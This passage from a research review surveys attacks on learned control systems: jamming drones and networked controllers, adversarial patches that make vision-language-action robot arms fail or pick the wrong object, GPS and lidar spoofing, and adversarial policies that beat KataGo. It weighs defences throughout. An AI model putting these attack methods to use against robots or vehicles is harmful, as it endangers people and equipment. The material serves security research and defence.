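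The results differ because they use different measures of jamming. If each jam blocks exactly one message, spreading the jams out only gives the receiver time to recover. If jamming is measured in seconds and the machine communicates rarely, a short burst at the right moment can block a message whose replacement comes much later.

*Optimal Denial-of-Service Attack Energy Management over an SINR-Based Network* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds a model of the radio channel. Jamming in this model only lowers the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), so some packets still get through. The attacker has a fixed amount of energy and must choose between many weak jams and a few strong ones.

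In one of the paper's simulated examples, the attacker has 50 units of energy and can use between 2 and 20 on each jam. The table shows the results of three of the options, calculated with the paper's formula for 20-bit packets. Without jamming, the receiver loses about 2% of packets.

| Energy per jam | Number of jams | Chance that each jam blocks its packet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 23% |
| 8.3 | 6 | 82% |
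| 20 | 2 | 98% |

Six jams produced the largest error at the end of the 30 time steps, while eight slightly weaker jams produced the largest average error over the whole period. In another example, even the weakest allowed jam blocked about 98% of packets, and the attacker did best with as many jams as possible.

The best time to jam also depends on the attacker's goal. Jamming at the end raises the final error most, while jamming in the middle raises the average error most. An ordinary loss just before or after the burst lengthens the run of losses, and a burst in the middle can be extended on both sides.

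Qin and colleagues also considered an attacker who overhears the acknowledgements and so knows which packets arrived. This attacker can adjust its power in response, which did more damage in simulation than a fixed power level. If energy use is penalised instead of capped, the attacker's best policy never uses less power when the receiver's error is larger. Zhong and colleagues extended this work to a jammer that harvests its own energy.

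All these estimation results measure how wrong the receiver is, which is only indirectly related to whether a machine crashes.

### A minimum number of jams

In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) calculated the minimum number of jams needed to cause a crash. They divide time into short ticks and assume that jamming a tick blocks every command in it. Their controllers are self-triggered, meaning each decision also sets the time of the next one.

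Their calculation uses a growth factor, G₁. It is the largest factor by which the machine's distance from balance, measured as √V, can grow in one tick without feedback. V itself is the square of that distance, so it grows by at most G₁² per tick. If the machine starts with V = V₀, then after N jammed ticks

V ≤ V₀ · G₁^(2N)

The controller is assumed to reduce V whenever a command gets through, so the same limit holds if the attacker spreads the N ticks out. A crash requires V to reach V_crit, which is possible only if V₀ · G₁^(2N) ≥ V_crit. Taking logarithms and rounding up gives the minimum number of jams:

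N* ≥ ⌈log(V_crit/V₀) / (2 log G₁)⌉

For the simulated pendulum, log(V_crit/V₀) is 3.29, so V has to grow about 27-fold before a crash. G₁ is 1.22 and its logarithm is 0.199, so the formula gives 3.29/(2 × 0.199) = 8.3, which rounds up to 9 ticks. V could grow at most 24-fold in eight ticks and 36-fold in nine. At 0.05 seconds per tick, nine ticks last 0.45 seconds.

Haroon and colleagues then jammed the simulated pendulum continuously from the start of each run. They needed 30 ticks, or 1.5 seconds, to crash at least 95 of 100 runs.

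| Machine | Calculated minimum | Measured for 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9 ticks | 30 ticks |
| Cart-pole | 3 ticks | 30 ticks |
| Quadrotor | 5 ticks | More than 80 ticks |

Some of this gap arises because the minimum assumes the machine always moves in the direction in which V grows fastest, while the measurement covers nearly all of a random set of starting positions. Haroon and colleagues also used the average starting value for V₀, so a run that starts closer to the edge could in principle crash sooner than the formula allows.

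A more serious problem is that the formula replaces the machine with a linear approximation and assumes that the held command is the one for perfect balance. But a jammer that strikes during a strong correction makes the machine hold that correction, as with the rod and its motor. Haroon and colleagues argue that the gap between the calculated and measured numbers is large enough to cover this effect. That is reasonable for the runs they measured, but it doesn't rule out an attack on the real machine that succeeds with fewer jams.

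The formula is still useful for quick comparisons, because an engineer can calculate it before building anything and see which changes help. Halving log G₁, the logarithm of the growth per tick, doubles the minimum number of jams before rounding. Widening the safe region helps much less, because the minimum depends only on the logarithm of V_crit.

### Three machines and three jammers

For the main experiment, Haroon and colleagues simulated a pendulum that a motor balances upright, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. A run ended in a crash when an angle or position passed a limit, such as a tilt of 12 degrees for the pole.

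Each machine had four controllers. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that engineers design by hand from a model of the machine, and it sent a command every tick. The other three were learned policies from *Learning When to Act* (2026), an earlier paper by the same four researchers. Each policy chose a command and how long to hold it, up to eight ticks. The three policies differed in how heavily training penalised frequent communication. A backup controller took over when a prediction showed the machine leaving its safe region.

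Three kinds of jammer attacked these controllers:

- The periodic jammer alternated bursts of four ticks with pauses, whatever the machine did.
- The greedy jammer predicted one tick ahead and jammed for eight ticks whenever V would rise.
- The learned jammer trained against one fixed controller at a time, with rewards for raising V and causing a crash and a penalty for jamming.

The table gives results against the hand-designed controller. Jam time per failure is the average number of jammed seconds in runs that ended in a crash.

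| Machine | Periodic jammer | Greedy jammer | Learned jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.400 s; crashed 3% of runs | 1.076 s; 87% | 1.136 s; 100% |
| Cart-pole | No crashes | 0.889 s; 95% | 0.876 s; 100% |
| Quadrotor | 1.994 s; rate not reported | 2.074 s; 58% | 0.755 s; 100% |

The learned jammer was the only one that crashed all 12 combinations of machine and controller in every run. On the pendulum and the cart-pole, however, it learned only to jam in one continuous burst from the first tick, much as the greedy jammer did. It needed 34 ticks on the pendulum and 35 on the cart-pole to crash 95% of runs, slightly more than the 30 that simple continuous jamming needed.

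On the quadrotor, the learned jammer did far better than the others, needing only 0.755 seconds of jamming against 1.994 for the periodic jammer and 2.074 for the greedy one. Haroon and colleagues think this is because the quadrotor can crash in three ways, by tilting too far, drifting sideways or changing height, which gives a jammer more to exploit. The learned jammer usually waited a tick and divided its jamming into 1.79 bursts on average, so a single continuous burst, the best strategy in the classical theory, was not the best here. Haroon and colleagues extend the grouping result to self-triggered controllers, but their version concerns the calculated upper limit on V, not the actual flight.

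The real advantage was probably larger than these figures show. Jam time per failure counts only the runs in which the machine failed, so the greedy jammer's 2.074 seconds don't include the energy it wasted in the other 42% of runs. The periodic jammer's figure for the pendulum is based on only 3% of runs.

At 10 watts, 0.755 seconds of jamming takes about 7.6 joules, so the attacker with 40 joules from the previous section has enough energy for five such bursts. Each burst lasts only 0.2% of a 400-second flight, so almost any limit on the long-run share of jamming would permit it. For a machine that crashes this quickly, the length of the longest burst matters much more than the average share of time jammed.

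### Do controllers that communicate less fall more easily?

A controller that sends fewer commands gives the jammer fewer messages to block. The learned policies for the cart-pole and the quadrotor allow a rough test of whether sending fewer commands makes failure easier to cause. The last three columns of the table give jam time per failure.

| Machine and communication penalty in training | Average time between commands | Periodic | Greedy | Learned |
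|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, low | 0.087 s | 0.592 s | 0.890 s | 0.545 s |
| Cart-pole, medium | 0.201 s | 0.342 s | 0.861 s | 0.320 s |
| Cart-pole, high | 0.316 s | 0.606 s | 0.906 s | 0.396 s |
| Quadrotor, low | 0.108 s | 0.602 s | 1.558 s | 1.068 s |
| Quadrotor, medium | 0.206 s | 0.637 s | 1.846 s | 1.237 s |
| Quadrotor, high | 0.257 s | 0.920 s | 1.830 s | 0.654 s |

On the cart-pole, the learned jammer needed 0.876 seconds to make the hand-designed controller fail, and less for all three learned policies. But the medium policy, which failed fastest, also failed in 31% of runs without any jammer, so it was already a poor controller. It also violates the minimum-jam formula's assumption that V decreases whenever commands get through. Excluding that policy leaves two learned policies, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation between training runs of the jammer.

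The quadrotor results don't show the same pattern. The learned jammer needed more time against two of the learned policies than against the hand-designed controller, and its results against the low and medium policies varied widely between training runs. The periodic jammer brought the quadrotor down fastest when the policy communicated most often, apparently because its bursts happened to coincide with that policy's commands. On the pendulum, the greedy and learned jammers needed about the same time against all four controllers.

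The controllers differed more clearly in how often the periodic jammer succeeded against them. On the cart-pole, it never crashed the hand-designed controller but crashed all three learned policies in every run. On the pendulum, its success rate rose from 3% against the hand-designed controller to 100% against learned control. The hand-designed controller sent a command every tick, so it could recover during pauses in the jamming. A policy that sends commands only occasionally may miss those pauses, so an attacker can succeed without knowing anything about the machine's state.

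Rare communication may not be the cause, because the hand-designed and learned controllers also differ in how they choose their commands. Haroon and colleagues didn't test a hand-designed controller that communicates rarely or a learned one that sends a command every tick. They conclude that a policy's internal structure matters more than how much it communicates. The evidence fits that explanation, but three learned policies per machine are too few to rule out others.

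A controller can save bandwidth without being slow to recover. De Persis and Tesi's controllers send rarely while the link works and more often when it fails. The learned policies stayed fixed while the jammers trained, so they had no chance to learn a similar response.

### Jammers that see less or miss

In the main experiment, the greedy and learned jammers received the machine's exact state. An outsider would have to estimate it from a camera or from radio signals. Haroon and colleagues therefore used noisy measurements to retrain the jammer for the quadrotor's high-penalty policy. The strongest noise was larger than the typical starting value of every state variable. In a separate test, they gave the jammer only position and tilt, not speeds.

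The quadrotor still crashed in every run. The learned jammer needed between 0.47 and 0.68 seconds across all these conditions, compared with 0.92 for the periodic jammer and 1.75 to 1.86 for the greedy one. The best result came from a jammer trained with moderate noise. This is more likely because the jammer with perfect information hadn't found the best strategy than because noise helped, as each figure averages only three training runs.

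Precise knowledge of the state therefore seems to save the attacker some energy, but it doesn't seem essential. Haroon and colleagues go further, saying the attack remains deployable under realistic sensing. Their tests cover noise and missing speeds for one policy on one simulated machine, but not delays in the jammer's own measurements. The jammer also trained on a simulation of the exact machine and controller it would attack.

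Every jam also succeeded, whereas distance, fading and limited power would make some fail on a real radio link. The learned jammer blocked about 19 ticks in an average attack on the quadrotor's hand-designed controller. If each jam had worked with the 82% probability from Qin and colleagues' example, all 19 would have succeeded only about 2% of the time. One command that gets through may not prevent a failure, but regular gaps in the jamming can, as the hand-designed controllers' resistance to periodic jamming shows.

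### Controllers that learn to survive interruptions

Gao and colleagues start with a given amount of jamming and learn a controller that can withstand it, rather than testing how much jamming an existing controller can withstand. They do this without an exact model of how the machine moves, using adaptive dynamic programming, a form of reinforcement learning that improves a controller using measured states and commands.

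The method first collects data while the link works and estimates a rate λ⁺, chosen so that errors grow more slowly than this without feedback. It then sets how fast the controller must correct errors when commands do get through:

λ⁻ = 2λ⁺ / (T − 1)

As before, the attacker may jam for a share 1/T of the time. If this share is 20%, T is 5, and the controller has to correct errors at half the rate λ⁺. At 50%, the required rate is twice λ⁺, and at 80% it is eight times λ⁺. These rates are twice those needed to break even. The margin is there because the proof uses different Lyapunov functions for the normal and jammed periods, so the measured danger can jump each time the link fails or recovers. The method then improves the controller in repeated steps until it hardly changes.

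Gao and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to keep its distance from the car ahead. After two seconds of data and 19 rounds of improvement, the feedback settings were within 3% of optimal. Under attack, the car kept its distance better than with either of two other controllers, one of which was also designed to withstand denial of service.

The proof guarantees success only if attacks start at most about once every 14.59 seconds on average. In the simulation, the controller still succeeded under a limit of one per second. As with the pendulum, the proven limit is much stricter than the simulated one, but it holds for every attack pattern within the proof's limits, and the simulation tested only one.

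The guarantee depends on favourable conditions. During an attack, the car stops using feedback but still adjusts to the movement of the car ahead, and the method assumes that this movement can always be measured or reconstructed. In the simulation, the acceleration of the car ahead followed a regular wave. The model also sets no limit on how hard the car can accelerate or brake. A real car has such a limit, so it may be unable to correct errors eight times as fast as they grow.

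The learned controller is also much simpler than most learned policies. It has six settings, three for feedback and three for anticipating the car ahead. The proof relies on both the car and the controller being linear, but neither a drone nor a neural network that flies it is linear. Cetinkaya and colleagues note that a strong enough attack can push a nonlinear machine out of the region where a linear approximation holds, and the machine may then become unstable.

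## Can placed objects and false sensor signals steer a robot or vehicle?

An attacker who controls what a camera sees or what a satellite receiver picks up can supply a machine with false information, and might use it to choose where the machine goes, whereas a jammer can only withhold information. Experiments from 2026 show that a printed pattern can make a robot arm fail most of the time, but there is much less evidence that a pattern can make the arm do something the attacker chose.

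Most of these experiments attack vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", into robot movements. At each step, a VLA typically outputs three numbers to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. Developers mostly train VLAs to imitate recorded demonstrations, not by the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Like the drone's policy, a trained VLA runs in a loop in which each movement changes the next camera image.

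### One pattern for many views

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker places in a camera's view to change what a model does. The 2017 attacks on Atari policies changed every pixel slightly and computed a new change for each image. A patch can change the pixels it covers as much as the printer allows, but it covers only a small part of the image. The same pattern also has to work as the camera, the robot arm and the light change.

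An attacker who edits a single image can exploit the exact value of each pixel, but a pattern tuned that closely may stop working when the camera tilts by a few degrees. Attackers therefore use a method called expectation over transformation, which looks for the pattern p that does the most harm on average over many simulated views:

p* = argmax_p E_t[L(t(x ⊕ p))]

Here x ⊕ p is the camera image with the pattern in it, and t is a random change in viewing conditions, such as a rotation or dimmer light. L measures how badly the policy responds, and E_t is the average over these changes.

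For example, patch A might make a robot fail every time in one view but only 10% of the time in two others, while patch B makes it fail 60% of the time in all three. A is the better attack in the first view, but B is better across all three, with an average failure rate of 60% compared with 40% for A. A patch usually has to be weaker in each view to work in the others.

An adversarial pattern is dependable only in the range of views that the attacker simulated. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) rotated their patch by up to 30 degrees either way, moved it by up to 10% of the image and changed its size by up to 10%, with mild changes in perspective and lighting. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrapped their pattern around a ball with a 3-centimetre radius and simulated every rotation, because a camera might see any side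 of it.

Size and position limit a patch much as transmit power and distance limit a jammer. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, varied the size of a patch in simulated attacks on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. The robot failed in 99% of runs when the patch covered 5% of the image and in 77% when it covered 2%. At 1% or less, the effect was modest. A printed patch that covers 5% of the image from one metre away covers only 1.25% from two metres, and turning it 60 degrees away from the camera halves that. The patch has no effect if the robot's arm blocks the camera's view of it.

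### The trial on an industrial arm

The clearest physical test so far is in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues), which a robotics journal accepted in May 2026. The test used the OpenVLA-7B model to control an industrial arm. The model received images of the workspace from one overhead colour camera. The adversarial patch was 18 centimetres square and stood on a rigid support, roughly facing the camera.

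The arm put a bottle into a pot in 72% of trials without the patch and 12% with it. It moved a toy tiger from one bowl to another in 58% of trials without the patch and 8% with it. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

Wang and colleagues ran no physical trials with an ordinary pattern of the same size, so some of the fall in the real arm's average success, from 65% to 10%, may come from putting any unfamiliar object in view. In simulations by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, OpenVLA succeeded in 76.8% of runs without a patch, 50.5% with a random pattern and none with an optimised one. The random pattern alone therefore eliminated about a third of the successes. If it had the same effect on the real arm, average success would fall to about 43%, and the design of the patch would account for the rest of the fall.

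The attacker in this trial could query the model and use whatever internal information the optimisation needed, but couldn't change the model's weights or command the arm. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access. In practice it is close to white-box, because the method computes gradients through the model and uses the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the image influences the output. Anyone can get this access to an open-source model, but a company's private model would be harder to attack this way.

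The attacker saw only the first frames of a run and had to design one fixed patch for the rest. In simulation, the robot failed in 58.7% of runs when the attacker had seen 10 frames and in 81.0% when it had seen 30. Computing the patch took about 50 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, and printing it takes even longer, so a physical attacker would probably need to watch an earlier run of the same task.

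Simple image processing hardly helped. Compressing each simulated image lowered the failure rate from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring it lowered the rate to 80.2%.

### Do simulated attacks survive printing?

Three of the 2026 papers give success rates for the same kind of attack in simulation and on a real robot. The table shows how often the robot completed its task, first without the attacker's object and then with it. The simulated figures for the ball are averages over the five tasks that Yang and colleagues also tried on the real robot.

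| Attack | Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, flat patch | OpenVLA | 19% with the patch | 65% → 10% |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, flat patch | OpenVLA | 77% → 0% | 72% → 23% |
| Yang and colleagues, ball | RDT | 58% → 27% | 43% → 18% |
| Yang and colleagues, ball | Pi0 | 76% → 37% | 60% → 28% |

The flat patch of Zhang, Yin and colleagues was less effective outside the simulator but still prevented most of the successes. They ran 100 physical trials for each condition and varied the camera's position, which is a harder test for a patch than keeping the camera fixed.

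The ball was about as effective on the real robot as in simulation. Yang and colleagues report that 81% to 82% of its effect carried over, measuring the effect as the drop in success rate in percentage points. But the real robot also succeeded less often without the ball, so its success rate had less room to fall. As a share of the successes without the ball, the ball prevented 54% in simulation and 59% on the real robot for RDT, and 51% and 53% for Pi0. Like Wang and colleagues, they didn't test a plain object of the same size.

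A robot with several cameras is harder to fool. The two-armed robot in this experiment had three, and the ball lowered its success rate in simulation by 31 to 40 percentage points when all three could see it, but by 14 to 19 points when only one could. A bigger ball wasn't always more effective, because one with a radius of 5 centimetres was more often partly outside the frame.

### Attacking a policy the attacker has never seen

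Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested whether an attacker needs the target's weights. They optimised patches on one policy, FastWAM, and used them unchanged against four others. Two of these, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, are world action models like FastWAM, meaning that they choose movements and also predict how the scene will develop. The other two, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 (called Pi0 above), are VLAs. The simulated patch was 25 centimetres square and lay under an object that the robot had to move.

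| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Same patch in the middle of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 81.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% | 74.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 50.5% |

The table gives success rates for one of the two patches, and the other did about as well. Random patterns did far less damage, so the patch's design mattered, and its position mattered almost as much. An attacker therefore needs to know roughly where the important object will be, even if the policy is secret.

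These policies differ in design, but Liu and colleagues tested them all on the same simulated tasks, and the attacker knew each scene's cameras and layout. The results show that a patch can transfer to an unfamiliar model, but not that it would transfer to an unfamiliar workplace. Liu and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot.

An attacker who can't see inside the target can still design a patch by observing its responses. Han and colleagues optimised one using only the movements that the policy chose. In simulation, OpenVLA failed in 86.0% of runs with this patch, compared with 39.5% with an ordinary picture of the same kind and 23.5% with nothing added. With default settings, the method needed about 205,000 queries per patch. The owner of an online service might notice that many queries, but wouldn't see them if the attacker bought the same robot and ran them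 on it.

They also made the patches look natural by starting from an ordinary picture and using an image-generating model to keep the result close to it. On six automated measures of image quality, these patches scored closer to the original scene than earlier ones. The scores don't show whether a person working beside the robot would notice the patches.

Han and colleagues also report a failure rate of 79.3% for "physical" patches, but they ran these tests in the simulator too. "Physical" here means that they designed the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained with data from real robots. For their test on an actual arm, they show what the arm did but give no success rate.

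### Making a robot fail or making it obey

Published attack success rates usually count every run in which the robot fails to finish its task, whether it knocks over a bottle or hands the bottle to the attacker.

The simplest way to control a robot is to make it stop. Han and colleagues asked a policy controlling a real arm to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they brought the printed patch into view, continued when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. In other runs, the patch made the arm move forward when it shouldn't have.

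The attacker can also choose which part of a task goes wrong. Liu and colleagues tested tasks in which the robot has to move two objects, and placed the patch under the second. Across five policies, the robot completed only 2% to 3% of these tasks. In 87% to 90% of the failed runs, it still handled the first object correctly. The attacker could target a different object by moving the same patch, but could still only make the robot fail to handle it.

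Making the robot carry out a different task is harder. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a real robot arm was instructed to pick up a toy bee, but the attacker wanted it to pick up a watch. A printed patch on the wall made the arm pick up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older method. If the two methods were equally good, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in about a quarter of such experiments.

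Redirecting a robot is difficult partly because the patch has to keep working after the robot changes course. Once the arm starts moving towards the watch, its camera images no longer match those from a normal run. The newer method therefore updates its training targets at the states the robot reaches under the patch. Even so, when the researchers transferred patches between variants of one VLA in simulation, the best redirected the robot in at most 12% of runs. So far, patches seem to transfer much better when the aim is to make the robot fail than when it is to redirect it.

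### After the patch is gone

Removing a patch gives the policy a clean image again, but it doesn't return the arm to where it should be. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured how much this matters for OpenVLA-OFT, which plans eight movements at a time and makes 20 per second. They saved the simulator's exact state at several points, removed the patch and let the same policy continue.

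The paper compares the patch with several other disturbances. The table shows how often the robot still completed its task after two seconds of each, counted from when the patch first had a clear effect. "Long" and "Goal" are two groups of ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that most of these papers use.

| Disturbance | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Movement errors of the same size, always in one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
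| Movement errors of the same size, in random directions | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The size of the robot's errors is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will fail. Random errors partly cancel out, but even errors in a constant direction did much less harm than the patch. Wu, Guo and colleagues don't identify the cause. The patch may affect the arm differently depending on what the arm is doing, and so also disrupt the robot's attempts to correct itself.

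None of this damage was necessarily permanent, since no object left the workspace and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of time. A longer time limit might have let some of those runs succeed. Recovery may also depend on how the patch disturbs the robot. Han and colleagues' frozen arm could continue once the patch was gone, presumably because it had stayed where it was.

Recovery also depends on how quickly a defence responds. Wu, Guo and colleagues trained a modified policy to cope with the patch and switched it on after a set delay, with the patch still in view. On the Long tasks, the robot succeeded in 47.4% of runs when the modified policy took over after 0.4 seconds, 20.5% when it took over after two seconds, and 7.7% without it. Simpler training on images with patches worked about as well, so the delay mattered more than the choice of method. These tests used digital patches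 at a fixed place in the image, and none of the work described here repeated them with a printed patch on a real arm.

### Training the robot to ignore the patch

Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that their patch drew the policy's attention away from the object and the gripper. Their defence, structure-aware fine-tuning, trains the policy to keep its attention on the areas that matter for the task. One copy of the model, the "teacher", receives clean images. A second copy, the "student", is trained to produce similar image features and attention when a patch is in view. The training also preserves the relationships between features in task-relevant areas.

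The defence changes only the part of the network that processes images, so the finished policy runs as fast as before. The table gives average success rates with and without the defence.

| Test | Original policy | Defended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no patch | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Simulation, patch | 0% | 71.4% |
| Real arm, no patch | 72.0% | Not reported |
| Real arm, patch | 23.0% | 65.0% |

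In the simulation, the attacker optimised a new patch against the defended policy. The defended policy still failed only 28.6% of the time, compared with 100% for the original policy, and most of its failures would have happened without a patch. On the real arm, the defended policy faced the same printed patch as the original, so the physical result shows only that the defence works against an attacker who doesn't adapt to it.

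Even the simulated attacker could adapt only in a limited way, because it kept the same attack objective. That objective puts most weight on drawing attention to the patch, which the defence trains the policy to resist. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues left the attention part out of the training, the failure rate on one group of tasks rose from 17.0% to 87.5%. An attacker might do better with an objective that changes what the policy does with the image without targeting attention. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tried three older attacks, and the defended policy failed in 26% to 27% of runs, but they describe re-optimising only their own attack. They name adaptive attacks by other researchers as future work.

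One good physical result is not enough to show that a defence works. An older defence used for comparison trains the policy to represent images with and without a patch in the same way. It raised success on the real arm from 23.0% to 40.7%, but the policy still failed in 96.6% of simulated runs against the new patch.

### False positions and false obstacles

An attacker can use signals instead of printed objects to cause false readings in some of the sensors on cars and drones, including satellite navigation and lidar. But a false reading doesn't necessarily cause a crash, and some are much more useful to an attacker than others.

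False satellite signals can steer a machine directly. Suppose the drone from the first section has to hover in one place, and false signals make its receiver report a position five metres east of the true one. The controller flies the drone west until the reported position matches the target, which leaves the drone five metres west of where it should be. Flying west is the correct response to that reading, so training the policy to resist adversarial images would not help.

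A sudden five-metre jump in the false position is easy to detect because the inertial sensor measures no matching movement. If the false position drifts by ten centimetres per second, it takes 50 seconds to reach the same error and looks more like ordinary inaccuracy. The slower drift gives the attacker more control, but the attacker has to keep the false signal convincing for longer.

False lidar signals can make an obstacle appear where there is none, or hide a real one. Whether the car reacts depends on how it combines successive scans. For example, a car might brake only when an obstacle appears in five scans in a row. If an attacker can fake an obstacle in 60% of scans, and each scan is independent, any particular five scans in a row have only an 8% chance of triggering the brakes. But at ten scans per second, the car would brake after about three seconds on average. The attacker's main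 difficulty may be keeping the signal aimed at a moving car for that long.

The same rule makes it easier to hide an obstacle. If the attacker can hide a real one in 60% of scans, the car needs about 16 seconds on average to detect it five times in a row. At 15 metres per second, it would travel 240 metres in that time. The same success rate at the sensor can therefore lead to a brief delay or a collision, depending on what the attacker fakes and how the rest of the car responds. These figures don't predict how real cars would behave, because real cars use more flexible rules and can compare lidar with their cameras.

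The robot-arm experiments avoid this problem by measuring whether the whole task succeeds, but their percentages don't apply to cars. This is because a VLA turns images almost directly into movements, while a driving system may track objects over time and check a planned route before it acts. Each extra stage can filter out a false reading or, like the five-scan rule, delay the response to a real one.

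## Can an attacker do harm just by taking part in the system?

Anyone who shares a road, a game or a network with a learned policy is part of what the policy observes. An attacker can therefore change the policy's input just by behaving differently, even when every sensor reading is accurate. In simulated sports and in the board game Go, this was enough to beat policies that do well against normal opponents. In mobile networks, power systems and sensor networks, most of the attacks also relied on sending false data that the rest of the system trusted.

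Say the drone from the first section has learned to stay two metres away from other aircraft. A second drone can keep it from landing by hovering over the landing pad. The camera shows the second drone's true position, and staying away is the right response. The attacker doesn't need access to the ground computer or any more power than the second drone uses to fly.

However, the attacker is limited to situations that its own actions can create. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian, who can step in front of a self-driving car but can't make a building disappear from its camera image. Similarly, a trader can send an exchange orders that a competitor's trading policy will see, but can't alter anyone else's orders.

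### Training against a frozen opponent

Gleave and colleagues assume that the attacker can play against the victim any number of times and see its actions but not its weights. They also assume that the victim has stopped learning, which is realistic because engineers usually freeze a safety-critical policy once they have tested it.

A frozen victim makes the attacker's task much easier. In a two-player game, the next state depends on what both players do. If the victim always follows the same policy, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment:

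T_A(s, a) = T(s, a, a_V)

Here a is the attacker's action, and a_V is the action that the victim's policy chooses in state s. As in the first section, T gives the probability of each next state. T_A describes the same game from the attacker's point of view. The attacker can then learn to win by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, meaning against earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of its victim's total, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

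In one of the games, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

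| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner doesn't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial policy | 86% | At most 1% |

The runner almost always won when it couldn't see the adversarial blocker, so the blocker must have won through what the runner saw, not by getting in the way. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the blocker's wins either, because opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of the time in this game.

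The attack was less reliable elsewhere. In sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses immediately, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents did. It also did poorly when both wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer inputs, 15 compared with 24 for the humanoids, but a four-legged robot may also be harder to unbalance.

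All these victims received the exact positions of their opponent's joints. A policy that observes its opponent through a camera may react differently, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Retraining against the last attack

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the attacker. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the original adversarial blocker's win rate fell to around 10%. A runner trained only against this blocker lost its ability to play against normal ones. A runner trained against both kinds still lost to normal blockers in 57% of games, up from 48% before this training.

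Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, but by lying flat on the ground so that the runner tripped over them. This suggests some progress, since confusing the runner no longer worked and the attacker had to obstruct it physically. Gleave and colleagues thought that more training against a wider range of attackers might help further.

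*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) later put that idea to a much harder test. Its attackers beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough positions to play at a superhuman level. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attackers themselves lost to human amateurs. They beat KataGo mostly by getting it to form a ring of stones and misjudge the ring's safety until it was too late to save the stones.

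KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, and the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then continued training the attacker against the new version, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variation on its old attack.

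They also trained an attacker that used a different trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched a moderate amount, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

Next, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training attackers and training the program to resist them. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had trained with, but a newly trained attacker beat it 81% of the time. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little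 from exploring the positions that attackers exploit.

The attacks were harder to carry out than these percentages make them sound. The attacker in the last test needed about 500 days of computing on a single data-centre graphics processor to win 60% of games at a lower search level. It also ran the victim's neural network during play to predict the victim's replies, and without this search it won only 13% of games. Someone who wants to obstruct a company's robot would rarely have a copy of its policy.

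Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used one language model to write rewards for training an attacker and a second to choose the rewards that worked best. In sumo, for example, the attacker could earn reward for unbalancing its opponent as well as for winning. The method then concentrates training on moments when a mistake would harm the victim most. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than with earlier methods. But to find those moments, the method replaces some of the victim's actions with random ones and measures the damage. An outsider can't do that to a deployed machine, so this step requires a simulator containing the victim or a good copy of it.

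### Shared data in mobile networks

In the contests, the attacker could influence the victim only through its own body. Participants in a network often supply data that others rely on, so they can also influence others through that data.

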